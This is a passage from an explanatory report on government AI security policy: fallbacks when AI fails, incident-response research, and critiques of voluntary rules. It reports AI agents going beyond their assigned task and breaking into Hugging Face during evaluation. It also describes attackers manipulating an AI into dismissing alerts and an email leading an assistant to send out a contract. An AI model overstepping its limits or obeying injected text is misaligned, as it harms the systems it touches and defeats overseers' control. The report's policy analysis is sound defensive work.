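Authorisation is slowest when an agency is under heavy attack. If 30 requests reach one duty officer at the same time and each takes five minutes to check, the last one waits two and a half hours for a decision. As with approvals for agents, the option works best if "consequential" covers only a few actions and excludes those such as blocking an outside address for an hour.

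An agency would switch to a **deterministic fallback** if its AI became unavailable, failed or behaved in ways that didn't fit its purpose. GAO uses "deterministic" for AI that follows strict rules and gives predictable outputs. The fallback could be a set of such rules or a manual procedure. Some agencies may also need one because they run out of budget for AI. ExecutiveGov reports that GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, expects federal use of AI to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory prices expire.

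Agencies would find it difficult to keep enough analysts for a manual fallback. In the earlier example, a SOC with an AI agent needed about six analysts instead of 21 to handle 1,010 daily alerts. Without the agent, those six could check 288 alerts a day at ten minutes each, leaving more than 700 unchecked. A fallback that had only been written down would therefore fail quickly, so agencies would have to rehearse it and decide beforehand which alerts to ignore.

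A fallback also needs something to trigger it. An outage is obvious, but if an attacker has manipulated the AI into dismissing one kind of alert, everything else may look normal. A fallback therefore protects much better against a broken AI tool than against a manipulated one. It is still well worth keeping for critical functions, since most agencies already have the capability.

### What institutes want researched

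GAO's three research options overlap with what other institutes have asked for. One option is identity management for agents, which means being able to tell which agent took an action and on whose authority. The Five Eyes agencies also want this. In Britain, a Lancaster University review for the government covered more than 9,100 sources and identified five gaps in the research. The later Greenwich review found little work on who controls what goes into openly shared models. In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, a list of hard questions it would like researchers to work on.

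NIST has focused on how to respond to AI incidents. More than 400 people took part in its workshop on the subject, and the workshop report concluded that response plans written for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete" when an incident involves AI. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a two-part update to its main incident response guide, with one part covering attacks on AI systems and the other covering misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

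That second part is needed because an AI system can do harm without any intruder. NIST also plans separate voluntary principles for capable agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or evaluation, as OpenAI's agents did in July when they broke into Hugging Face. Investigators of such cases need records of what each agent read and did, and NIST intends to study what those records should contain. This is probably the most useful research on any of the lists, because nobody can count or explain AI incidents without good records.

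### Criticisms and replies

Critics often complain that security rules produce compliance without security. The UK code shows how this could happen. An auditor can confirm that a company has assessed the risks of its assistant's permissions, but the assessment may be wrong, and a stranger's email may still get the assistant to send out a contract. Standards for AI should therefore include tests by people trying to break the system, as well as documents. The complaint is much weaker for basic precautions, because a checklist that required strong passwords and a second login step would probably have stopped the attack of February 2026.

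A company that sells recruitment software in London, Paris and New York could easily end up reading the NCSC's guidelines, the UK code, two ETSI standards, the AI Act and NIST's drafts. Several of GAO's experts named fragmented regulation as a key challenge. In the CSET brief *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) worry that useful research is easily lost "in the sea of collective AI efforts". They offer a reference guide that translates broad goals into practical steps, which is helpful but also gives companies another document to read.

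There are fewer distinct sets of guidance than the number of titles suggests. The British code and the ETSI standards are largely the same text at different stages, and NIST's overlays reuse a catalogue that federal agencies already know. The main problem is that some documents look alike but have different legal effects. Meeting the European Standard, for example, doesn't establish compliance with European law. Governments could fix much of this by publishing official tables that show which provisions of one document satisfy those of another.

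Most of the rules are also voluntary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has objected that ministers' October 2026 pledges on incident reporting put no duty on AI developers. Developers are often the only people who can see that the same attack is working against many customers, so leaving them out would lose some of the best information.

The usual reply is that binding rules go out of date, and NIST's workshop participants made a similar point about detailed guidelines. This is a good reason to avoid writing technical requirements into law, since a law that specified defences against prompt injection in 2023 would be outdated now. But it doesn't answer Polo, because a duty to report a serious incident within a few days doesn't depend on any particular technology. The EU already imposes such a duty on makers of digital products. Even in the United States,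 a GAO official has suggested that Congress revisit the main law on federal agencies' security in 2027 because of AI, according to ExecutiveGov.

Institutes also depend heavily on companies for their facts. GAO took its two examples of attacks from industry reporting. Eleven of the 17 organisations that contributed to the 2023 guidelines were companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists witnesses from Google, a security start-up and the Frontier Model Forum, which the largest AI developers fund.

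Excluding companies altogether would be hard and would make the advice worse, since they run the systems that attackers target and have most of the records. But a security company gains if officials think attacks are increasing, and an AI developer gains if officials think its products are safe, so neither should be the only source for a claim that decides how public money is spent. As customers, governments could get some independent evidence by refusing to buy an AI security tool unless its supplier lets independent testers attack it and publish the results, including how many attacks it missed and how many false alarms it raised.
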